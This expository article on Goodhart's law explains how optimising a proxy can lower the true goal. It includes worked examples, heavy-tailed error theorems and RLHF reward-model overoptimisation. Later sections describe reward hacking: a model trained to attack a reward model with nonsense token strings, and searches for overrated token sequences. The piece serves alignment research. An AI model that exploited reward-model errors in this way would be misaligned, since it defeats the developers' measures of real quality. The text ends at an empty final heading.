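# Optimising a proxy for human values: early gains, later harms, and the extension of moral judgement to extreme cases

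## Proxies, optimisation pressure and extreme outcomes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. Universities count citations to judge research, schools use test scores to follow learning, and video sites track the minutes people spend watching. To optimise a proxy is to select or change things to raise the number. This often works at first, because things that score higher on a sensible proxy also tend to be better. Under stronger optimisation, the link can weaken, disappear or reverse, so that the number keeps rising while the thing people wanted stops improving or gets worse. Economists described this pattern in the 1970s, and it has since become a central worry in artificial intelligence (AI), where engineers train systems to raise a score. A related worry arises in moral philosophy when people apply principles that fit everyday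 cases to very strange ones.

### Goal, proxy and error

Write G for the goal, meaning what people actually value in an outcome, M for the proxy, and X for the error, the difference between the two. Then for every outcome

M = G + X.

An outcome can be a job applicant, a tax policy or a paragraph from a language model. G can be something that nobody is able to compute. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of being a good scientist, which is very hard to put into a formula. Institutions therefore use "impact" as a proxy, but impact also needs a measure, so they use citation counts as a proxy for impact.

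How a proxy's error varies across outcomes matters more than how large it is. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus 5 for every outcome. The proxy is wrong everywhere, but it ranks outcomes exactly as the goal does, so the outcome with the highest M also has the highest G. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a constant error like this one to show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to decline. Harm follows only if the error is larger for some outcomes than for others and optimisation favours the outcomes where it is large.

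### Measuring the pressure

There are several ways to measure how hard someone optimises a proxy. The simplest is to rank a large pool of outcomes by M, keep only the highest-scoring ones, and use the share kept, α, as the measure. A university that admits the top 1 per cent of its applicants by exam score optimises harder for that score than one that admits the top half. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model pressure similarly, as a threshold that M has to clear.

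Best-of-n suits systems that produce candidates on demand, such as language models. The user draws n candidates independently, scores each with the proxy and keeps the top scorer. At n = 1 there is no optimisation pressure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the selected candidate scores higher on the proxy than a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, so best-of-100 is roughly as selective as keeping the top 1 per cent.

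Neither recipe fits a system that engineers have retrained, because retraining leaves no pool or threshold to look at. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers that case too. For each output y, let p(y) be its probability before optimisation and q(y) its probability afterwards. Then

KL = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ).

To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, then average over everything the optimised system produces. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. Keeping the top fraction α makes each remaining output 1/α times likelier, so the divergence is log(1/α), or 4.6 for the top 1 per cent (with natural logarithms). For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 at n = 100 and only 8.2 at n = 10,000.

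Several papers treated that formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is in effect a fair coin, a system with two equally likely outputs. Always choosing the better one at most doubles its probability, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69. The formula, however, grows without limit as n grows. It is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, as is usual with long passages of text.

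KL divergence also measures how far a system has moved from its starting distribution without showing whether it has moved towards outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless (G = 0), and a proxy that wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. Raising the probability of a correctly scored output to 0.7 produces a divergence of 0.28 but lowers the average overestimate. The average overestimate rises when the probability of the overrated output goes from 0.33 to 0.40, even though the divergence is only 0.013.

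### Goodhart's law and four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. He presented a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists it as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He was describing monetary policy, in which a central bank may find that some measure of money moves reliably with the wider economy and start to restrict it. Financial institutions then invent new assets that do the same job but that the measure doesn't include.

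Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Read literally, this is too strong, since many targets remain passable measures. How well a proxy holds up as a target depends on why it was correlated with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can make the two diverge.

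*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, the outcomes with the highest M will tend to have both a high G and a large positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets a team that is good, but not as good as the general link between height and ability suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, at least in their simple model with normally distributed noise, where harder selection still raises the expected value of G. Expecting less of the top scorers can remove the disappointment, but that alone does not usually produce a better team.

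*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone checked the proxy. A wind gauge that is accurate on ordinary days may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings no longer track the damage as they did before. In such cases X can be close to zero throughout the familiar range and large outside it, so even extensive checks inside the range will not reveal the problem.

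*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where long answers tend to be good only because informative answers run long. Selecting for length then makes answers longer but no better, so M rises entirely through X.

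*Adversarial* failure needs another party with aims of its own. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The social scientist Donald Campbell was thinking of this sort of corruption when he formulated a law very close to Goodhart's, arguably before Goodhart did. The other party need not be a person. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space of possible programs or plans is bound to include some that work by manipulating the measure.

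According to *Embedded Agency*, the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as pressure increases: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, a trial at low pressure will mostly reveal the noise problem, which is the easiest to correct, and someone who has corrected it may conclude too early that the proxy is safe.

### Shortfall, lost gains and net harm

People who say a proxy "stopped working" may mean any of three things. In a *shortfall*, the goal rises, but by less than the rise in the proxy would lead one to expect. The tall basketball team, for example, plays worse than forecast but still better than a team picked at random, so the coach has no reason to stop selecting for height. With *lost gains*, the goal rises to a peak and then falls as the pressure increases, but remains above its starting level. Optimising less would have produced a better result. *Net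 harm* begins when the goal falls below its starting level, at which point it would have been better not to optimise at all.

Overoptimisation is the stage at which further increases in the proxy lower the goal. It includes lost gains and net harm, but not shortfall, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of a shortfall as evidence of overoptimisation.

The mathematical literature classifies outcomes differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the correlation between M and G among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when that correlation is near zero and further optimisation is useless, and strong when it is negative and further optimisation is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) instead consider the average value of G as optimisation pressure grows without limit. In their "benign" case, the correlation fades to zero but G still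 approaches its maximum. In the weak case G stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The outcome depends heavily on whether extreme errors are very rare (light-tailed) or less rare (heavy-tailed). In practice, their weak case is ambiguous because G may settle above or below its starting level.

### Three answers

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) presents an example small enough to work by hand, in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt.

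| Answer | Base probability | True quality (G) | Proxy score (M) | Error (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Trick | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The proxy's score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature, which the trick answer has a lot of. The proxy would do well in a test on ordinary samples, because the good answer outscores the middling one, the trick answer appears only once in fifty tries, and the correlation between M and G is 0.88.

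Gans raises the proxy by training the model under a KL penalty and shows that average quality tends to 0.4 as the penalty shrinks. Best-of-n leads to the same place with simpler arithmetic. Take n = 4. The middling answer has the lowest score, so it wins only if all four draws are middling, which has probability 0.49⁴ = 0.058. The trick answer has the highest score and wins unless all four draws miss it, with probability 1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078. The good answer wins the rest of the time, 0.865. Expected quality is therefore

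0.865 × 0.9 + 0.058 × 0.6 + 0.078 × 0.4 ≈ 0.844,

up from 0.743 for a single draw. (The KL divergence at n = 4 is 0.47. The usual formula gives 0.64, too high because a system with only three answers repeats itself constantly.) The same steps give the other rows below. The "forecast" column contains the quality that a statistician would predict by fitting a straight line to quality and proxy score at n = 1 and extending it.

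| n | Chance of the trick answer | Expected proxy score | Forecast quality | Actual expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.613 | 0.863 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.624 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.32 | 0.626 | 0.888 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.637 | 0.910 | 0.466 |

Up to n = 4, the only problem is a small shortfall. From n = 5 to n = 18, the system loses gains it had already made. At n = 19 it is worse than it was with no optimisation, and beyond that its quality falls towards the trick answer's 0.4. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only that column would not notice the decline.

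A single formula accounts for the shape. Expected quality at any n equals

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

The last term is the loss from sometimes returning the middling answer. It roughly halves with every extra draw, so by about n = 5 selection has almost nothing left to gain from reducing it further. The middle term shrinks by only 2 per cent per draw as the chance of drawing the trick answer grows. That answer is so rare in any one draw that it takes dozens of draws to become likely. Selection therefore helps early by weeding out a common fault that the proxy scores correctly, and does harm later by favouring a rare fault that the proxy rewards.

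The curve changes when the proxy's mistakes fall on different outputs. Wahi works through a model with five outputs and an average starting quality of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises quality to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10, much as in the example above. Wahi then uses the same outputs with a proxy whose biggest mistake is to overrate the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of all draws. Quality now falls to 0.18 at n = 2 and keeps falling as n increases, with no early gain.

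## Selecting on a noisy measure: how the tail of the error decides the result

In an example as small as Gans's three answers, the result depends on which output the proxy overrates. Real proxies usually misjudge every output a little, for many unrelated reasons, so it is natural to treat their errors as random noise. Whether hard selection on such a proxy is harmful or at worst wasteful depends on how often very large errors occur, and on whether the noise is unrelated to the goal, so that good and bad outcomes are subject to the same errors.

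### Why the highest scorer is seldom the best

Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) uses examples from sport and wealth to explain why an extreme value of one measure rarely comes with an equally extreme value of another. Height helps in basketball, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player (about 6 feet 7 inches) and do not play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were good, but not the best of their time. The richest people tend to be clever, but their wealth is far more unusual than their intelligence.

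The essay explains each case without assuming a hidden trade-off, such as that very tall players might lose agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but doubts that there is one behind every pair of correlated measures. On a plot with the proxy running across and the goal running up, each person is a point. If the two are correlated, the points roughly form an ellipse that tilts upwards to the right. Because an ellipse has no sharp corner, its rightmost point, where the proxy is highest, is a little below and to the right of its top, where the goal is highest. So the person who scores highest on the proxy is usually not the person who does best on the goal.

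Lewis adds a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Ten people four standard deviations above average in intelligence will be about average in conscientiousness, and so small a group is unlikely to include anyone far above average. For every ten people at four standard deviations, there are several hundred at three, enough for a few to be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those few are richer than anyone in the more intelligent group, although the more intelligent group is richer on average.

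Statisticians know the effect as regression to the mean. When proxy and goal are both normal and we rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an outcome with proxy score m has an expected goal of r × m, where r is the correlation. (Lewis multiplies by r² instead, and so concludes that if the proxy explains half the variance in the goal, a score of +4 predicts a goal of +2. The correlation is then 0.71, and the right prediction is about +2.8.)

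With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 outcomes by proxy has an average score of 3.24 and an average goal value of 2.92. For the best of a million, the averages are 4.86 and 4.38. The shortfall grows from 0.32 to 0.49, but the goal value keeps rising however large the pool. Without the rescaling, M = G + X again, with an independent error X, and the best of 1,000 has an average score of 3.60, of which 2.92 comes from the goal and 0.68 from the error. For the best of a million, the goal contributes 4.38 and the error 1.03. Harder selection increases both in the same proportion.

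Lewis applies this to charities, concluding that the one that looks best is probably not the best, but that donors have no better candidate to pick. Donors also need not be alarmed if the proxy seems to stop predicting among the finalists. In the normal example, the correlation within the top 1 per cent is only 0.54, largely because the scores there are so alike. Similarly, an employer who checked a hiring test only on the people who had passed it would underrate the test.

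### Three errors that differ only in their tails

All of this assumes normal errors, and normal distributions have unusually thin tails. Suppose that G is either 0 or 1 with equal chance, so that half of all outcomes are good and half are worthless. The error X is independent of G: good and worthless outcomes suffer errors of any given size equally often. We keep only the outcomes with M above a threshold t. A good outcome clears the threshold if its error exceeds t − 1, and a worthless one needs an error above t, so the expected goal of what we keep is

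P(X > t − 1) / [ P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t) ].

We can compare three error distributions. The first is a power law, with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1. The second is exponential, with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ for positive x. The third is standard normal. Without selection, the expected value of the goal is 0.5 in every case.

| Threshold t | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
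| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.73 | above 0.999 |

With normal error, stricter selection keeps improving the result. With exponential error, the gain stops growing by t = 1, and raising the threshold further neither helps nor harms. With power-law error, the gain rises and then nearly disappears. It peaks early. The threshold t = 2 keeps 62 per cent of all outcomes and t = 3 keeps 18 per cent, and by t = 10, which keeps about 1 per cent, most of the gain has gone.

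The result depends on how many times more likely a good outcome is to clear the threshold than a worthless one, which is P(X > t − 1) divided by P(X > t). Under normal error, this ratio rises from 3 to 7 to 17 as t goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Under exponential error, it is always e, or about 2.72. Under the power law, it falls from 4 at t = 2 to 1.23 at t = 10 and 1.02 at t = 100. Errors above 100 are then almost as common as errors above 99, so a good outcome's one-point advantage barely improves its chance of clearing the threshold.

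The tail of X is heavy if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Otherwise the tail is light. The exponential distribution is a borderline case of a light tail. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe how the makeup of a very high score changes at this border. When both goal and error have light tails, a very high score most probably combines a fairly high goal with a fairly high error, because an extreme value of either one is too unlikely. When both have heavy tails, that combination is unlikely, and a very high score comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error. If the error has the heavier tail, the score almost always comes from the error.

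### The general theorems

A year later, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso published the theorems behind this picture in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They use the title phrase for cases in which the proxy rises without limit but the goal ends up no better than it would have been without optimisation.

Their theorem for heavy-tailed error covers selection above a threshold t, with X and G independent. It shows that the expected goal of the selected outcomes returns to the plain average of G as t grows, provided three conditions hold. First, G must have a finite mean. Second, X must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is very large. Third, the goal's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, so that for some p greater than 1,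 tᵖ · P(G > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero. The power-law column in the table is a simple instance, because the goal there never exceeds 1 and P(G > t) is therefore zero once t reaches 1.

The companion theorem also assumes independence, and requires that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tend to zero. Normal errors meet this condition. Exponential errors don't, because their ratio stays at 1/e, and they aren't subexponential either, so neither theorem covers them. If the condition holds and G has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected value of G among the selected outcomes grows without limit, however thin or thick the tail of G is.

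These results describe where the goal ends up, but someone using a proxy also wants to know how far they can safely optimise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an independent power-law error, whose density falls as x^(−β) with β above 3. In this model, past a certain threshold, the correlation between M and G among the selected outcomes turns negative. This happens because power-law errors that exceed x do so by an amount that is, on average, proportional to x. A poor outcome needs a larger error to clear the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to the worst of the selected outcomes.

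They derive a rule of thumb from this model, which is that the share of candidates kept should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49 per cent, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few proxies for anything people value come close to that.

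However, the numbers are too pessimistic even for the model that produced them. A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, but the paper uses a different value when it sets the size of the error. With the correct variance, a correlation of 0.9 and β = 3.5 (the value in the paper's plots), the expected goal peaks at about 0.90 when the top 10 per cent are kept. At the top 1 per cent it is still 0.78, against 0.5 with no selection. The warning still holds after this correction, because even when a proxy has an impressive overall correlation, the expected goal can peak well within the range of selectivity that employers and universities use every day.

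The warning is weaker under other assumptions about the tails. For normal variables, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a usable correlation persists until the share kept is around exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. At a correlation of 0.99, that is about one outcome in 50 billion. A power-law tail in the goal also helps. If it is heavier than the error's, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1. In one plotted case where the goal's tail is thinner than the error's, the decline starts only at about one outcome in four million. With log-normal error, which arises when many small factors multiply, their computations showed the goal rising, falling and then rising again, though they express doubts about the numerical accuracy. Even if the second rise is real, it could not last for a bounded goal, because log-normal errors are subexponential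 and, by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, the goal's average eventually returns to its starting value.

### Why a KL penalty does not help against heavy tails

Threshold selection is a poor description of how engineers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Engineers subtract from that reward a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the original model. They hope this will keep its output close to text on which the reward model is reliable.

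Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails the hope fails. Given any heavy-tailed distribution of reward, any target however high and any KL budget however small, some altered distribution reaches the target within the budget. This part of their work does not assume independence. The proof moves a small probability, about c/t, onto outcomes above a high threshold t. The average then rises by at least about c, and the cost in KL divergence is roughly

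(c/t) · log( 1 / P(X > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a given rise in average error falls towards zero as t rises. With the power-law error from the table, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outcomes. A system that made them occur once in a hundred would raise the average error by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion outcomes, and making them occur once in 100,000 would also raise the average by about 20, at a divergence of 0.00015. With exponential error, the divergence needed does not fall towards zero. Making errors above 1,000 occur once in a hundred would raise the average by about 10, at a divergence of about 10.

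The proof extends the result to language models using two facts about how they write: each new token is added to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, a model can therefore reach arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays near zero. At such a small divergence, a light-tailed goal can barely improve, so the model behaves almost as it did before, except that it very rarely produces an output with extremely high reward.

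Best-of-n avoids this problem because it can never make an output more than n times likelier than before. Turning a one-in-a-million error into a one-in-a-hundred error takes about 10,000 draws, with a KL divergence of 8.2 rather than 0.08. KL divergence is an average, so a huge change in the probability of something rare has little effect on it. Other measures penalise such changes more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio before taking the logarithm. At order 2, it is about 4.6 for both of the power-law changes above, so going further into the tail doesn't reduce it.

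With light tails the KL penalty does behave as intended. A small divergence then permits only a small change in the average. If the error is also independent of the goal, something stronger holds. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each output's original probability by e^(M/β), and because M = G + X, this factor splits into e^(G/β) · e^(X/β). Independence keeps the two parts from interfering. The goal therefore ends up distributed exactly as if engineers had optimised G itself at the same penalty, with the error coming along as a passenger. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the expected goal grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided that G has no upper bound. (The argument needs an optimal policy to exist at every penalty, which excludes exponential tails as well as heavier ones.)

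This does not prove that training with a heavy-tailed reward would go wrong. The low-divergence policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more probably increase both reward and divergence, and progress towards the goal might increase too. They worry more about the common practice of holding divergence at a fixed value. A model can then raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, but it has to offset the added divergence. It can do this by exploiting less often, which loses a lot of reward, or by letting its ordinary answers return to their original quality, which loses very little.

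Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but has a drawback if what people want is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia-1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the written texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

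Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The search found nothing worth exploiting. If Llama used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, because the sequence was so improbable to begin with. They concluded that the rewards were light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors without proving it, and acknowledged that their search had covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. (A model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many outputs, so its tail cannot be heavy in the strict sense. What matters is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range they cover.)

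Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 rewards for each of two partly written solutions to a competition mathematics problem, scored by the newer Skywork-Reward-V2. The body of the distribution is often skewed, but the upper tail closely follows a truncated normal curve. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives reason for some caution about the method, pointing out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates stayed stable when the cut-off for "extreme" changed.

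A reward model whose scores are light-tailed on ordinary text can still give extreme scores to text optimised for high reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to attack a Skywork reward model with strings of tokens that did not have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the attacker's rewards developed a markedly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, while the score from a separate reward model, which stood in for the goal, rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties, the tail was thinner and the separate score levelled off without declining.

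Another of their experiments comes close to isolating the tail as a cause. They raised the magnitude of a proxy reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10, kept its sign, and trained on the result. This preserves the order of all answers and changes only how far apart the scores are. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model clearly rose and then collapsed, and the gap between the two scores widened as the power increased. Under Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score mostly rose and then levelled off. (Stretching the scores also weakens a fixed penalty relative to the reward, so some of the effect may come from extra optimisation pressure.) The change would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the order. How heavy a proxy's tail is therefore depends partly on the scale used for the score, and this matters only for training methods that respond to the size of a reward rather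 than its rank.

Engineers cannot safely optimise as hard as they like even if rewards are mostly light-tailed, though the theorems seem to imply that they can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that quality fell when learned rewards were strongly optimised. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found the same in tasks with checkable answers. In best-of-n with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically rose and then declined while the proxy score kept rising. The rewards ran from 0 to 1, and a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail in the sense used here. (The paper calls some prompts "heavy-tailed", but this means that many responses to them score close to the maximum.) The theorems also assume that error and goal are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think quality falls because this assumption fails.

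### When the error depends on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, a better outcome is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear any threshold, so selection must either favour better outcomes or be neutral between them. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise, and the reasoning extends to best-of-n and to any other rule that never prefers a lower score to a higher one. Independent noise, however heavy its tail, can therefore erase the gains from selection but cannot push the expected goal below its unselected average, so net harm requires an error that depends on the goal. Even the negative correlations that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart end, in their independent model, with the goal back at that average.

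Very little dependence between the error and the goal is enough to make strong selection much worse than a lottery. Suppose again that the goal is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that the proxy measures good outcomes with a standard normal error and worthless ones with a normal error of twice the standard deviation. Both errors average zero and have thin tails, so the proxy is unbiased for every outcome and only less precise about the worthless ones. Keeping the top 55 per cent (t = 0.5) raises the expected goal from 0.50 to 0.63, but keeping the top 16 per cent (t = 2) brings it back to exactly 0.50. It falls to 0.25 at the top 4.5 per cent (t = 3) and to 0.06 at the top 1.2 per cent (t = 4).

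Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample to show that obvious ways of relaxing independence fail. The goal is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact except for outcomes within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always belongs to one of these middling outcomes with a large positive error, and the expected goal returns to average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with a worse result, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail becomes slightly thicker as the goal gets worse. Under strong enough selection, the highest scores come mostly from the outcomes with the thickest tails, which are the worst ones, and the expected goal falls without limit.

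Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more systematically. Besides the benign, weak and strong cases, their classification includes "no Goodhart", in which the proxy stays positively correlated with the goal among top scorers and the goal approaches its maximum. Their summary of what theorists have established looks like this:

| Tail of the goal | Tail of the error | If independent | If dependent |
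|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart | Not studied |
| Light | Light | Benign | Benign (jointly normal case) |
| Light | Heavy | Weak | Strong (one constructed case) |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which is heavier | Not studied |

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result in the entry for two light tails with dependence only for a goal and error that are jointly normal, with the goal varying more than the error. The expected goal is then a linear function of the proxy, so if selecting on the proxy raises the expected goal at low pressure, it also does so at high pressure. Correlation between goal and error changes only the slope. If the goal has variance 1 and the error variance 1/4, each extra point of proxy raises the expected goal by 0.8 points when the two are uncorrelated, 0.71 when their covariance is +0.25, and 1 when it is −0.25. Thin tails without joint normality are not enough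 to prevent a reversal, since the example with two sizes of normal error has equally thin tails and reverses completely.

In their heavy-tailed case, a lighter tail can, surprisingly, be worse. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors are likelier when the goal is low. Overall, the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately (η/m)^(b−1). As m rises, this tends to zero, the lowest value the goal can take, and it falls faster when b is larger. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4.

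The comparison depends on how one measures pressure. A threshold of 10 is also stricter when large errors are rarer, keeping about 1 outcome in 100 for b = 3 and about 1 in 1,000 for b = 4. The share kept and the expected goal follow the same formula, so keeping the top 1 per cent gives an expected goal of about 0.01 whatever the tail. In this example the dependence causes all the damage, and a lighter tail only means that reaching a given score takes more selection.

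A critic who commented beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought it implausible from the outset that a proxy's error would be independent of the true value. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar conditions, and the usual worry is that optimisation leads to unfamiliar ones, where it may not. Smiling faces are a fair sign of happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of people far outnumber real people. An expert can judge an ordinary research proposal, but perhaps not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. These are examples of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal and adversarial failure, whereas independent noise models only the regressional kind.

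El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm that suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. They present the result as suggestive only, but it shows how an algorithm that changes its users can cause very large errors in the measure used to choose it.

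Kwa and Thomas had conceded the point about independence in their post. Ambitious plans probably vary more in value than modest ones and are also harder to judge, so the error would grow with the stakes. They noted that dependence can also help. A formal proof is easy to check even when it is brilliant, and a proxy that is more accurate about excellent outcomes than about poor ones in the far tail behaves quite differently from one that is less accurate about them. In the example with two sizes of normal error, strong selection works better when the good outcomes have the larger error than when the errors are equal.

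Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the theorems. They argue that harm is the plausible default under strong optimisation, because the gap between what developers want and what an AI system ends up optimising is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good result, and because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are right about the breaking point, since tests on ordinary outcomes reveal little about the far tail or about how errors there relate to the goal. But the theorems that yield net harm also have narrow conditions. They require errors that favour bad outcomes at the top of the scale, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect such errors from an arbitrary proxy. The case for harm as the default therefore has to come from knowledge of how particular proxies fail.

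## An objective that leaves out something people value

Net harm requires an error that depends on the goal, and one way to get such an error is to measure only some of the things people value. If the measured and unmeasured things need the same money, time or attention, an optimiser can raise the score by diverting these resources from the things the score omits. Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, illustrated it with the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which rewards only one part of a teacher's job.

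### Idle resources first, then trade-offs

Suppose welfare is G = ln(a) + ln(b), where a and b are the amounts of two goods, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. Resources limit a + b to 10, and the proxy counts only a. At the start a is 2 and b is 3, which leaves 5 units unused.

| Stage | a | b | Idle | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.79 |
| Idle resources used up | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.04 |
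| Two units taken from b | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Almost all of b taken | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

The optimiser first turns the idle resources into a, which makes nobody worse off. Once these run out, every further unit of a must come from b. By then b is scarcer, and a small increase in b adds over twice as much welfare as the same increase in a (1/3 against 1/7), so each trade lowers welfare. Welfare falls below its starting level at about a = 9.36, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero. The best feasible outcome, which the optimiser never reaches, is a = b = 5, with welfare of 3.22.

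This example involves no randomness. If we write the proxy as M = ln(a), which ranks outcomes exactly as a does, the error is X = −ln(b). This error stays constant while b stays at 3 and grows as b shrinks. Anyone who tested the proxy in the first phase would have seen it rise exactly in step with welfare.

Welfare can start to fall once the slack runs out, but it may not fall immediately. From a = 1 and b = 8, the slack is gone at a = 2, yet trading b for a keeps improving welfare until a reaches 5. The early gain also depends on how the optimiser works, because the proxy gives it no reason to use idle resources before taking from b. If the optimiser took every added unit of a from b, welfare would rise only from 1.79 to 1.83 before falling.

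### The general model

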